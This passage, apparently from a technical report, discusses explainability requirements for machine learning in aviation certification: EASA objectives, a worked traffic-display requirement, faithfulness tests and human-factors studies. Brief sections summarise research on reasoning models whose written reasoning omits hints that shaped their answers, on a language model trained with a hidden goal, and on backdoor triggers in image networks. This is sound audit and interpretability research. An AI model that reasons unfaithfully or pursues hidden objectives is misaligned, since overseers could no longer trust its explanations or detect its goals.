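If the radar also misses 1% of the aircraft that the camera misses, perhaps because they are small wooden gliders, the rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. That is close to the catastrophic objective, even though both detectors are far from perfect. The input numbers are invented, but they are large enough for developers to measure. Developers could collect the camera's misses from ordinary traffic, which is far more common than traffic on a collision course, and count how often the radar misses the same aircraft.

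Much of this result comes from the rarity of threats, and the FAA limits how far designers can rely on that. It generally doesn't accept a design in which a single failure, combined with an operating condition, leads to a catastrophe. Designers therefore need a second, independent detector even if the calculated risk is acceptable with one. The threat rate must also be independent of the miss rates. Gliders tend to fly on warm afternoons, when haze may hide them from the camera. If threats are more common in those conditions, developers have to measure the camera's miss rate in those conditions rather than across all weather.

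## How is explainability written and checked as a safety requirement?

Monitors and extra sensors can detect some of a learned component's errors. In an advisory system, the pilots may detect others, but only if they have a reason to doubt a wrong output. Regulators treat providing that reason as part of explainability.

### Two audiences

In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an AI application produces its results. The information must also come at the right time and in the right amount of detail.

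EASA divides explainability by who needs it. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want to know in detail how the model works. Operational explainability is for pilots, air traffic controllers and other users, who need enough information to judge an output. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's June 2026 draft, reports that the draft keeps this division. Issue 2 contains nineteen objectives.

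| Objectives | Audience | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 to EXP-03 | Engineers, authorities, investigators | List who needs explanations, what each of them needs, and the methods that will provide it |
| EXP-04 | The same | Have the system indicate how confident it is in its output |
| EXP-05 to EXP-07 | The same | Monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within their limits |
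| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | The same | Record the monitoring results and the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |
| EXP-10 | Users | Decide which outputs need an explanation |
| EXP-11 and EXP-12 | Users | Make explanations clear, and relevant enough for users to judge whether a decision is appropriate |
| EXP-13 and EXP-14 | Users | Set the level of detail, and let users adjust it where the system allows customisation |
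| EXP-15 and EXP-16 | Users | Set when explanations appear, and provide more on request |
| EXP-17 | Users | Ensure that each explanation is valid |
| EXP-18 and EXP-19 | Users | Train users to handle the monitoring results, and tell them about unsafe operating conditions in time to act |

Developers can check many of these objectives, such as those for a confidence indication, an input monitor or a recorder, without knowing why a network gave a particular answer. EXP-17 is harder to check. EASA suggests means of compliance for EXP-11 to EXP-16 but none for EXP-17, so applicants have no agreed way to show that an explanation is true.

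For accident investigations, the agency wants enough recorded data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, stored in crashworthy memory if the system is on an aircraft. Because the model is frozen, investigators could run it on the recorded images and reproduce the error. They would still need other methods to find out why the model made it.

### Severity or automation?

EASA expects the development objectives to apply at every AI level and to vary mainly with criticality, which depends on how serious a failure would be. The operational objectives depend on how much the system does for the user.

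| AI level | Explanation needed in operation |
|---|---|
| 1A: adds to what the user perceives | Nothing beyond existing cockpit design rules |
| 1B: helps the user choose, for example a diversion airport | Enough to support the user's decision |
| 2A and 2B: acts under the user's oversight | Enough to cooperate or collaborate with the system |
| 3A: acts alone unless a person overrides it | Enough to decide whether to override |
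| 3B: acts with no user involved | None |

This scheme can miss a safety need. EASA gives a cockpit display that detects other aircraft as one example of Level 1A, which doesn't require any new explanation to help pilots notice errors. But when Cima and colleagues assessed a similar system, they found that the severity of misleading traffic information depended on whether anyone noticed the error.

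Existing rules partly meet this need. Section 25.1309 requires systems to tell the crew about unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act, and EXP-19 closely follows its wording. But a network can place an aircraft in the wrong position even when every part of the system is working. The safety assessment must therefore specify what the crew needs to be able to recognise.

### From a failure condition to a requirement

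A hypothetical traffic display is designed for an aircraft that flies in light traffic. Its learned component combines a camera network with a radio receiver that picks up the positions other aircraft broadcast. Once in 1,000 flight hours, the display shows another aircraft more than 300 metres from its true position. If the pilots can tell that the position is wrong, they ignore the symbol and look outside, and the failure is minor. If they can't, they may turn towards the aircraft they want to avoid. The engineers class that failure as only major because there is little traffic.

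The objective for a major condition is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, so the share of false positions that the crew can't recognise may be at most

$$\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-3}} = 1\%.$$

The engineers also need a time limit. Suppose the display first shows the other aircraft at 3 kilometres and the two are closing at 240 knots, or about 123 metres per second. They would meet in 24 seconds. If the pilots need 15 seconds to look outside and turn, the display has about 9 seconds to warn them, and the engineers might allow it 5. They can now write the requirement:

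> Within 5 seconds of showing another aircraft more than 300 metres from its true position, the display shall indicate to both pilots that the position is unreliable and name the sensor responsible. It shall do so correctly for at least 99% of such errors within the ODD.

Each part has a test that the system could fail.

| Part | Test | The system fails if |
|---|---|---|
| What the display shows | Replay encounters in which the position is known to be false | No mark appears |
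| To whom | Put crews in a simulator without telling them which positions are false | Pilots overlook the mark or misunderstand it |
| How soon | Measure the time from the error to the mark | It takes more than 5 seconds |
| How faithful | Replay the encounter with only the named sensor's data corrected, then with only the other's | The error survives the first correction or disappears after the second |

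A mark that names the wrong sensor counts as a failure, because the pilots might switch to the one giving incorrect readings. Missing, late and unfaithful marks therefore all count toward the same 1%. The simulator sessions support a separate judgement about the crew, since the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to estimate the probability of pilot error.

By the zero-failure rule, the developers need about 300 independent encounters with a false position, all marked correctly, for 95% confidence. Collecting these in normal flight would take about 300,000 hours, so the developers would have to create most of the errors artificially. The test would then cover only the kinds of error they thought of, as with monitors.

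The requirement supports the following rows of the FHA.

| Failure condition | Effect on the crew | Severity class | Safety objective, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| False position, correctly marked in time | Slightly more work | Minor | About 10⁻³ |
| False position, with no mark or a wrong, late or unclear one | May turn towards the other aircraft | Major | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Correct position, marked as unreliable | Slightly more work | Minor | About 10⁻³ |

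The mark makes the failure in the second row rarer without changing its severity class, so the function stays at level C. If the aircraft flew in busy traffic and that failure became hazardous, the permitted share of unrecognised errors would fall to one in 10,000, and the test would need about 30,000 encounters. EASA wouldn't currently accept the component, because a hazardous failure requires level B.

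The third row matters because false positions are rare. If the display shows ten aircraft an hour and wrongly marks 1% of the correct positions, the crew would see a false mark every ten hours and a genuine one about every 1,000 hours, so they would have good reason to ignore both. For half the marks to be genuine, the display could wrongly mark no more than about one correct position in 10,000.

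The component also needs independent evidence that its output may be wrong, such as a disagreement between the camera and the radio. If the other aircraft doesn't broadcast its position, the component has only the network's confidence, which may be high even when the network is wrong. Suppose 5% of false positions involve such aircraft and the network is overconfident in half of those cases. Then 2.5% of false positions go unmarked and the display fails its requirement. Adding radar might help, but rewording the display would not.

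No test result could show that a model had failed the requirement "the model shall be explainable", because the wording doesn't specify who needs the explanation, when they need it, or what they have to do with it. An engineer could meet the requirement by producing a coloured map of important pixels a week after the flight.

EASA suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations, and that a user in a time-critical situation may have no use for one in real time. This guidance needs care here, because a crew that trusts the traffic display too much needs the mark most. The designer could show the mark and the sensor's name immediately, and leave the rest of the explanation until after the encounter.

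### Arguing that an explanation is good enough

Ward and Habli (2020) of the University of York give developers a structure for this argument in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems*. An assurance case is a safety argument, like the dependability cases described earlier, and a pattern is a reusable outline for part of one. Their pattern starts from the claim that a model is interpretable enough for its intended use. Developers support this claim by arguing that they chose the right method and format for the context, which includes the time, setting and audience.

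For the traffic display, the context is two pilots with a few seconds to react, the format is a mark and the name of a sensor, and the method is comparing the sensors. An investigator with several months and the recorded images would need a separate argument with a different method. The pattern helps reviewers notice a mismatch, such as a pixel map offered to pilots in flight, but the 1% and the 5 seconds still have to come from the safety assessment.

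*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* also makes explainability an assurance goal for an agent from Project Bluebird. The project is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs the UK's en route air traffic control.

### Methods for engineers

In their study for EASA and Daedalean, Cima and colleagues first note that groups use "explainability" and "interpretability" in different and sometimes conflicting ways. In the explainability chapter, they survey existing techniques and consider which gaps in learning assurance, "if any", these could fill. They separate methods that describe a whole system from those that explain a single output. EASA later took its examples for EXP-03 from this study, but calls them illustrative because they apply mainly to networks that process images.

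| Method | What it explains | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Filter visualisation | The model | Draws the visual patterns that parts of the network respond to |
| Maximally activating inputs | The model | Finds the images that make a chosen part of the network respond most strongly |
| Generative methods | The model | Create artificial images to show what the network has learned |
| Saliency map | One output | Highlights the pixels that influenced the output most |
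| Local approximation | One output | Fits a simple model to the network's answers on inputs close to the one in question |
| Activation visualisation | One output | Shows which parts of the network responded to the image |

Suppose the traffic network reports an aircraft where there is only a cloud. A saliency map might highlight the cloud's bright edge, and the engineers could collect more images of clouds and retrain the network. This is useful for development, and EASA wants explanations to help engineers find bias and unintended behaviour. But the map is of little use to a pilot who has only 9 seconds.

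### Does a high-severity function need an explanation?

EASA calls explainability a key property for any safety-related AI system, but concedes that learning assurance may not make the inner workings of a complex network transparent enough. Trained networks lack the evidence that traceability provides for conventional software, and explanations could replace some of it.

The sign detector might have learned to respond to the red lights beside No Entry signs rather than to the signs themselves. It would then pass every test at airports that have the lights but fail at airports that don't. A saliency map could reveal the problem from a single image, even when the test results are excellent.

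Others think evidence of performance is enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors often rely on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and that demonstrated accuracy can matter more than an explanation. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam doubt that current explainability methods can justify individual decisions, and recommend rigorous validation instead.

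Their argument is convincing for minor failures, and perhaps for major ones, because developers can collect enough test data to support the claim. It doesn't carry over to catastrophic failures, for which no practical test is long enough. Explanations of individual outputs don't fill that gap, because they are better at revealing faults than at showing that none remain. The number of outputs that engineers can examine limits what they can claim, as it does with local robustness proofs.

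EASA doesn't rely on them completely. It accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the "AI black box", and its framework includes separate measures to reduce the remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal to surround learned components with simpler systems is one way to reduce that risk.

A different objection is that an explanation computed after the fact may be false. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She reasons that if a simple explanation matched the model on every input, nobody would need the original model, so the explanation must be wrong for some inputs.

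An average measure of agreement between a network and its explanation can miss the failures that concern safety engineers. Suppose a network errs on 1% of inputs and a simple explanatory model agrees with it on 99%. The 1% on which they disagree could be exactly the network's errors. The explanation would then describe a model that is always right and leave out the failures. For this reason, the test for the traffic display uses only encounters where the position is false.

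### Measuring faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what made the model give its output. It can be clear, plausible and helpful without being faithful. The tiny network used earlier to illustrate formal proof shows how an explanation can go wrong:

$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1).$$

One common way to make a saliency map is to measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Suppose a model has one input, *x*, and its output is 1 at *x* = 5. If a small change in *x* leaves the output at 1, the method gives *x* an importance of zero, even though setting *x* to 0 changes the output to 0.

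That second step is a deletion test, a common way to measure faithfulness. Let *S* be the set of pixels that an explanation calls important. The tester removes them and measures the drop in the model's score:

$$\text{drop} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } S).$$

If removing the pixels the explanation highlights cuts the score for "aircraft" from 0.9 to 0.2, but removing the same number of random pixels cuts it only to 0.8, the explanation has probably found something that matters. However, an image with a hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the hole itself may lower the score. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by retraining the network on images with the pixels removed. In their test, several popular methods were no better than choosing pixels at random.

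Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used a simpler check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers. A saliency map that depends on those weights should then change completely. Some methods produced almost the same map as before, probably because they were mainly picking out edges in the image. An engineer could see the outline of an aircraft in such a map and wrongly conclude that the network had recognised the aircraft.

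Written explanations have the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%, so most of the explanations left out a cause of the answer.

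This result doesn't apply directly to a camera network, and both models date from early 2025. But *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA's draft covers large language models. If one of them recommended a diversion airport and gave fluent reasons, the applicant would have to show under EXP-17 that those reasons had led to the recommendation. The applicant could test this by changing a stated reason, such as the weather at the airport, and checking whether the recommendation changes when it should.

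### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin instead proposes using models that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a sum of a few weighted inputs. The explanation is then the calculation itself, so it can't differ from what the model does. She argues that these models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful, named quantities.

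Dalla Corte's runway adviser meets that condition. Developers could compare its network with a simple formula that projects the helicopter's current speed and turn ten seconds ahead. If the formula stayed within the tolerance as often as the network, the network would be hard to justify. The formula would also be conventional software that developers could trace to a requirement, so the restrictions on learned components would no longer apply.

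Images are harder because a single pixel has no meaning that a rule could use. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) proposes a compromise in which a network first predicts concepts that people have named, and a second, often simple, model computes the answer from those concepts alone. For a sign detector, the concepts might be "red background", "white bar" and "round symbol". An engineer can see which concept was wrong and test each one separately. However, the first step is still an opaque network, and later researchers found that the concept scores can carry information beyond what their names describe.

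Faithful explanations aren't always understandable. A decision tree with 10,000 branches shows every step from input to output, but no pilot could use it and an engineer would struggle to review it.

### Where the regulators differ

EASA is the most specific about explainability, partly because of European law. Its 2025 proposal responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, lists explainability among the proposal's key elements and quotes EASA as classifying systems by their level of authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion.

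In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA describes transparency and explainability more broadly, as the information people need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. An applicant could provide much of that in a manual. This summary for other authorities doesn't replace the definition in Issue 2, which concerns how the system produces its results.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) follows EASA's framework. The CAA's *Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* presents explainability as one of the framework's four building blocks and states that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes are inadequate for some aspects of machine learning.

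The FAA's 2024 roadmap has no such list of objectives. It warns against describing AI as if it were a person, and treats AI as a tool for which people remain responsible. For large aeroplanes, § 25.1302 already requires cockpit equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously where its behaviour matters to the crew's tasks. An applicant could justify the traffic display's mark under that rule and § 25.1309 without using the word "explainability".

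The SAE and EUROCAE committee's main standard covers development and assurance, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE lists a separate draft report on human-factors concerns, ER-43, with a target date of December 2026. Explanations for pilots would fit more naturally in that report, but a report on concerns may not contain requirements. The main standard is unfinished, with publication planned for the end of 2026 according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), so its final position on explainability is not yet settled.

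ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification from outside aviation, describes ways to meet different stakeholders' explainability objectives. Applicants could use it to choose a method, but would still have to derive the limits for their own aircraft from the FHA.

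## Do explanations help people catch a wrong output?

The requirement for the hypothetical traffic display assumes that pilots who see a mark on a false position will ignore that position. To test this assumption, researchers have to measure separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. A display that makes pilots suspicious of everything would help them reject false positions but also make them ignore real aircraft. Overall accuracy doesn't separate these two rates. If a model is right 99% of the time, a pilot who always accepts its output is also right 99% of the time but catches no errors.

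### Pilots

*Pilots and Pixels* (Ellenrieder, Ellenrieder and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the traffic display. In it, 74 licensed pilots watched three videos online, recorded from the cockpit of a small aircraft in a flight simulator, and counted the other aircraft. Boxes marked the aircraft that a detection system had supposedly found. In one video the boxes were all correct, in another a box marked an aircraft that wasn't there, and in the third an aircraft had no box. For 39 of the pilots all boxes looked alike, while for the other 35 a box was paler if the system had low confidence in it. The researchers left out more complex explanations because pilots have to decide quickly, so "explainable" here means only that the display showed the system's confidence.

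In her dissertation, *From Assistance to Empowerment*, Jourdan (2024) gives the share of pilots who counted correctly. She is the first of the two Ellenrieders, writing under her new name.

| What the system did | All boxes alike | Paler boxes for low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marked an aircraft that wasn't there | 8% | 66% |
| Missed a real aircraft | 8% | 11% |
| Made no error | 87% | 91% |

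The paler boxes made a difference of about 58 percentage points for false detections (95% confidence interval 31 to 85). They made almost no difference for missed aircraft, usually the more dangerous error, because there was no box to shade. No pilots counted aircraft without a system, so the experiment can't show whether they would have spotted the missed aircraft on their own.

The result for false detections also depends on the system having low confidence when it is wrong. An overconfident network would draw a solid box around a cloud, and the pilots would probably do no better than the group whose boxes all looked alike. The pilots who saw shading also reported a higher workload when the system marked a non-existent aircraft, rating it 5.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for the others.

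Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, studied incomplete advice. They put 32 professional pilots in a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320 and asked them to choose diversion airports. In one scenario Hamburg had closed, and the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. The system didn't account for the many other Hamburg flights that would also divert there and fill the airport. Of the eight pilots who had a table of airports but no recommendations, one chose Hanover without considering the traffic. Of the eight who saw recommendations only once the emergency began, six did. The risk of this error was six times as high in the second group, but with so few pilots the confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.92 to 39.

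The system highlighted unfavourable values in red, which partly explained its ranking. Zhang and colleagues did not test the highlights separately, but no highlight could have revealed a factor that the system ignored. The researchers had even told the pilots that the system considered only what was in the table. Pilots considered Berlin's slightly wet runway harmless, but many of those who saw it highlighted in red found it hard to disregard. In interviews, 17 of the 32 pilots asked what the system took into account, while only three wondered why it had made a particular recommendation.

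### Air traffic controllers

Two projects in SESAR, the European research programme on air traffic management, tested explanations with controllers. Neither project deliberately gave the controllers wrong advice, so the results are about acceptance and understanding.

In the MAHALO project, a system suggested turns for aircraft that were on course to come too close to each other. Westin, Borst and colleagues report results for 32 controllers in Italy and Sweden in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Each controller saw three levels of explanation: a line showing the new heading, the line plus a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and both plus text giving the reason. The level of explanation had no significant overall effect, though acceptance tended to be lower with more explanation.

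That trend isn't necessarily bad, because the explanations may have helped controllers recognise advice they disagreed with. The explanations showed the distance the system aimed to keep between aircraft, which controllers could compare with their own preference. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, the controllers who already preferred a similar distance typically left it unchanged, while the others changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles. This isn't evidence that controllers would catch a dangerous solution, though, because they can also disagree with safe ones.

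*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, ARTIMATION project) tested three displays with 21 experts and students. A plain display showed only the proposed solution, another added a heat map of safe and conflicting paths, and a storyboard presented the solution step by step. Participants understood the plain display better than the storyboard. Every expert preferred the plain display, mainly because it was quicker to use, and some controllers warned that the heat map could hide information on the radar. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, 2026) also studied heat maps with controllers, measuring workload, acceptance and intention to use the system.

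Acceptance is a poor measure of whether people catch errors. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, followed up an earlier finding that controllers sometimes rejected their own previous solutions when they believed a machine had produced them.

### Showing confidence or showing reasons

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Liao and Bellamy compared the effects of showing a model's confidence and explaining its predictions. They asked members of the public online to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. When the display showed the model's confidence, people followed the model more often where it was confident and less often where it wasn't. An explanation of how much each fact had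 contributed to the prediction had no such effect. Neither display made the final decisions more accurate; people can tell that the model is unsure and still not know the right answer.

Later work on language models suggests the same about confidence. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a language model. When the model expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less and answered more accurately, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

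These averages don't show what happens when a system is confidently wrong, which matters most for a safety assessment. The design of *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) can isolate this case. Participants decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They receive advice from an AI system or a human analyst, with high or low confidence, and the advice may be right or wrong. An aviation trial could combine the same conditions and report separately how often people catch confident errors.

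### When an explanation makes errors harder to catch

An explanation can make a wrong output more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found much the same in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), where people judged product reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press article from iStart, describes an experiment in which people screened ideas. Written explanations made them especially likely to follow the system's advice to reject an idea, even when the idea was good.

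An explanation can make users' decisions more accurate overall even though they accept more wrong outputs. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time, and an explanation raises the share of correct outputs that users accept from 90% to 95%, but also raises the share of wrong outputs they accept from 30% to 40%. The share of decisions that are correct rises from about 90% to 95%, while undetected errors increase by a third.

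Even a completely faithful explanation can have this effect. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Those who could see the formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

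The best answer to this objection is that most of these explanations justified the output without making it easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 people, many of whom solved mazes with help from an AI system. Explanations reduced over-reliance when using them to check the answer took much less effort than solving the maze. On the traffic display, the explanation "camera and radio disagree, look left" would give the pilot a quick way to check the output.

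Another option is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, for example by asking for a decision first or delaying the recommendation. Participants who were made to think first relied less on wrong advice than those who simply received a recommendation with an explanation. They liked the most effective designs least, so choosing a design by user preference would probably lead to the wrong choice.

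The A320 pilots may have shown the same effect. Two of the eight who saw only recommendations thought of the traffic at Hanover, and both had ignored the recommendations and considered their own options. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that helped pilots assess airports throughout the flight and added recommendations in an emergency. With that version, three of eight pilots chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with six of eight who saw only recommendations. The groups are too small to show that the design caused the difference.

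*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié and Kebir, 2026) used workshops with expert controllers to work out when explanations should appear and how selective they should be. The resulting interface gives short reasons that a controller can act on. This deals with the complaints about time and clutter in ARTIMATION, but workshops can't show whether controllers would catch more errors.

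### What a catch rate is worth

Suppose a learned component produces misleading outputs at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per flight hour and crews catch 90% of them. Undetected ones then occur at a rate of

$$10^{-4} \times (1 - 0.9) = 10^{-5} \text{ per flight hour}.$$

That rate meets the objective for a major failure condition. For a hazardous condition, the rate would have to be 10⁻⁷, so crews would need to catch 99.9% of wrong outputs. The catch rate does not change the severity class.

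The 90% figure needs supporting evidence. If crews in a simulator caught 45 of 50 misleading outputs, the best estimate would be 90%, but the true rate could be lower. The table gives exact binomial limits at 95% confidence, assuming that the 50 events are independent.

| Missed in 50 events | Upper limit on the share missed | Undetected rate at that limit, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
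| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 12.1% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 19.9% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

With five misses, the trial supports a catch rate of only about 80%, and the undetected rate could be twice the major objective. To show that crews catch at least 90%, the applicant could allow one miss in 50 events, or five in about 103. Showing that the system meets the hazardous objective would take about 3,000 events without a miss.

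Independence is hard to achieve with people. If ten crews face five events each, a crew that misunderstands the display may miss all five. In the extreme case, each crew catches everything or nothing, so five misses mean that one crew in ten failed, and the upper limit is 39%. A crew that has just seen a false output will also be watching for the next, so the trial should ideally use one event per crew. If the 10⁻⁴ is also a 95% upper limit, the applicant can be only 90% confident that both limits hold.

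An assessment should credit an explanation only for catching errors that crews would otherwise have missed. In the experiment with 74 pilots, shading the boxes reduced the share of uncaught false detections from 92% to 34%. At 10⁻⁴ false detections per hour, the uncaught rate would fall from 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is still more than three times the objective for major failure conditions. If half of the errors were missed aircraft instead, the rate would fall only to about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵. Even if pilots then caught every false detection, the missed aircraft would keep the uncaught rate at 4.4 × 10⁻⁵.

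Under the FAA's position on pilot error, these figures can't be used in a fault tree, but they could still help specialists judge whether the crew can be expected to respond correctly. If a trial showed that a fifth of crews might miss the error, the specialists would have good reason to decide that the crew can't be relied on to catch it.

### From the laboratory to the cockpit

Errors are far more common in experiments than they would be in service. Two of the three videos each pilot watched contained an error. At a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would see a misleading output about once in 12 years. People tend to miss what they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. If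 the share of misleading outputs that crews miss also rose fourfold, from 10% to 40%, the rate of undetected misleading outputs would be 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

Habit may make this worse, because pilots may check less carefully after months of correct advice, which a 13-minute online session can't reproduce.

Pilots in a real cockpit have other advantages in catching a wrong output. The pilots in the online experiment couldn't move their heads, query a controller or consult another instrument, and the A320 pilots decided alone, whereas an airliner has two pilots who can check each other. Professionals also respond differently from the public. In ARTIMATION, experts agreed with the proposed solutions less often than students did. On the other hand, pilots watching a video don't have to fly the aircraft while they watch, and they know that someone is studying how they use the system.

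The laboratory catch rates therefore can't be applied to flight, and it isn't clear whether they are too high or too low. The causes of the failures probably apply in flight too, because a confidence display can't mark an aircraft that the system never detected, and a list of reasons can't mention traffic that the system didn't consider. To measure a catch rate for a particular aircraft, the applicant would need to put working crews in a full simulator and, after many uneventful sessions, introduce an error that they don't expect.

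### Can engineers find planted faults?

If explanations are too slow or too persuasive for the cockpit, developers can keep them for their own use. Engineers have more time than pilots and can follow up a suspicious result with further tests. Researchers check whether this works by planting a known fault in a model and seeing whether an explanation reveals it.

An early result was encouraging. For *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a model to distinguish wolves from huskies using photographs in which all the wolves stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 students with some training in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing which parts of each image had influenced the prediction, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

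Snow is easy to see, and the mistakes gave the students a clue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues set harder tests in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). The explanation methods could reveal a false cue in the background but didn't reliably identify mislabelled training images. People who were given the explanations to help them judge whether a model was defective mostly relied on its predictions instead.

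In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanation methods reveal false cues that the engineer doesn't already suspect. The methods worked badly, especially for cues with no visible shape, such as a blurred background. Some also made a sound model appear to use a false cue. A saliency map that could reveal the sign detector's reliance on red lights would be much less likely to reveal its reliance on a slight blur from the camera used at one airport.

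*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested interpretability methods on image networks with hidden triggers planted in them. Methods that highlight important pixels often failed to identify a trigger even in images that contained it. Methods that generate new images to show what the network responds to were more useful for finding triggers that nobody had specified, but they also missed many.

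Engineers may do better when they can combine methods. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the one without that access failed. All four knew there was something to find, whereas an engineer reviewing an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is.

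A success rate from such tests can't go into a safety calculation either, because it covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought of planting. But once an explanation makes engineers suspect the red lights, they can check without relying on the explanation, by removing the lights from the test images and measuring how many more signs the network misses.
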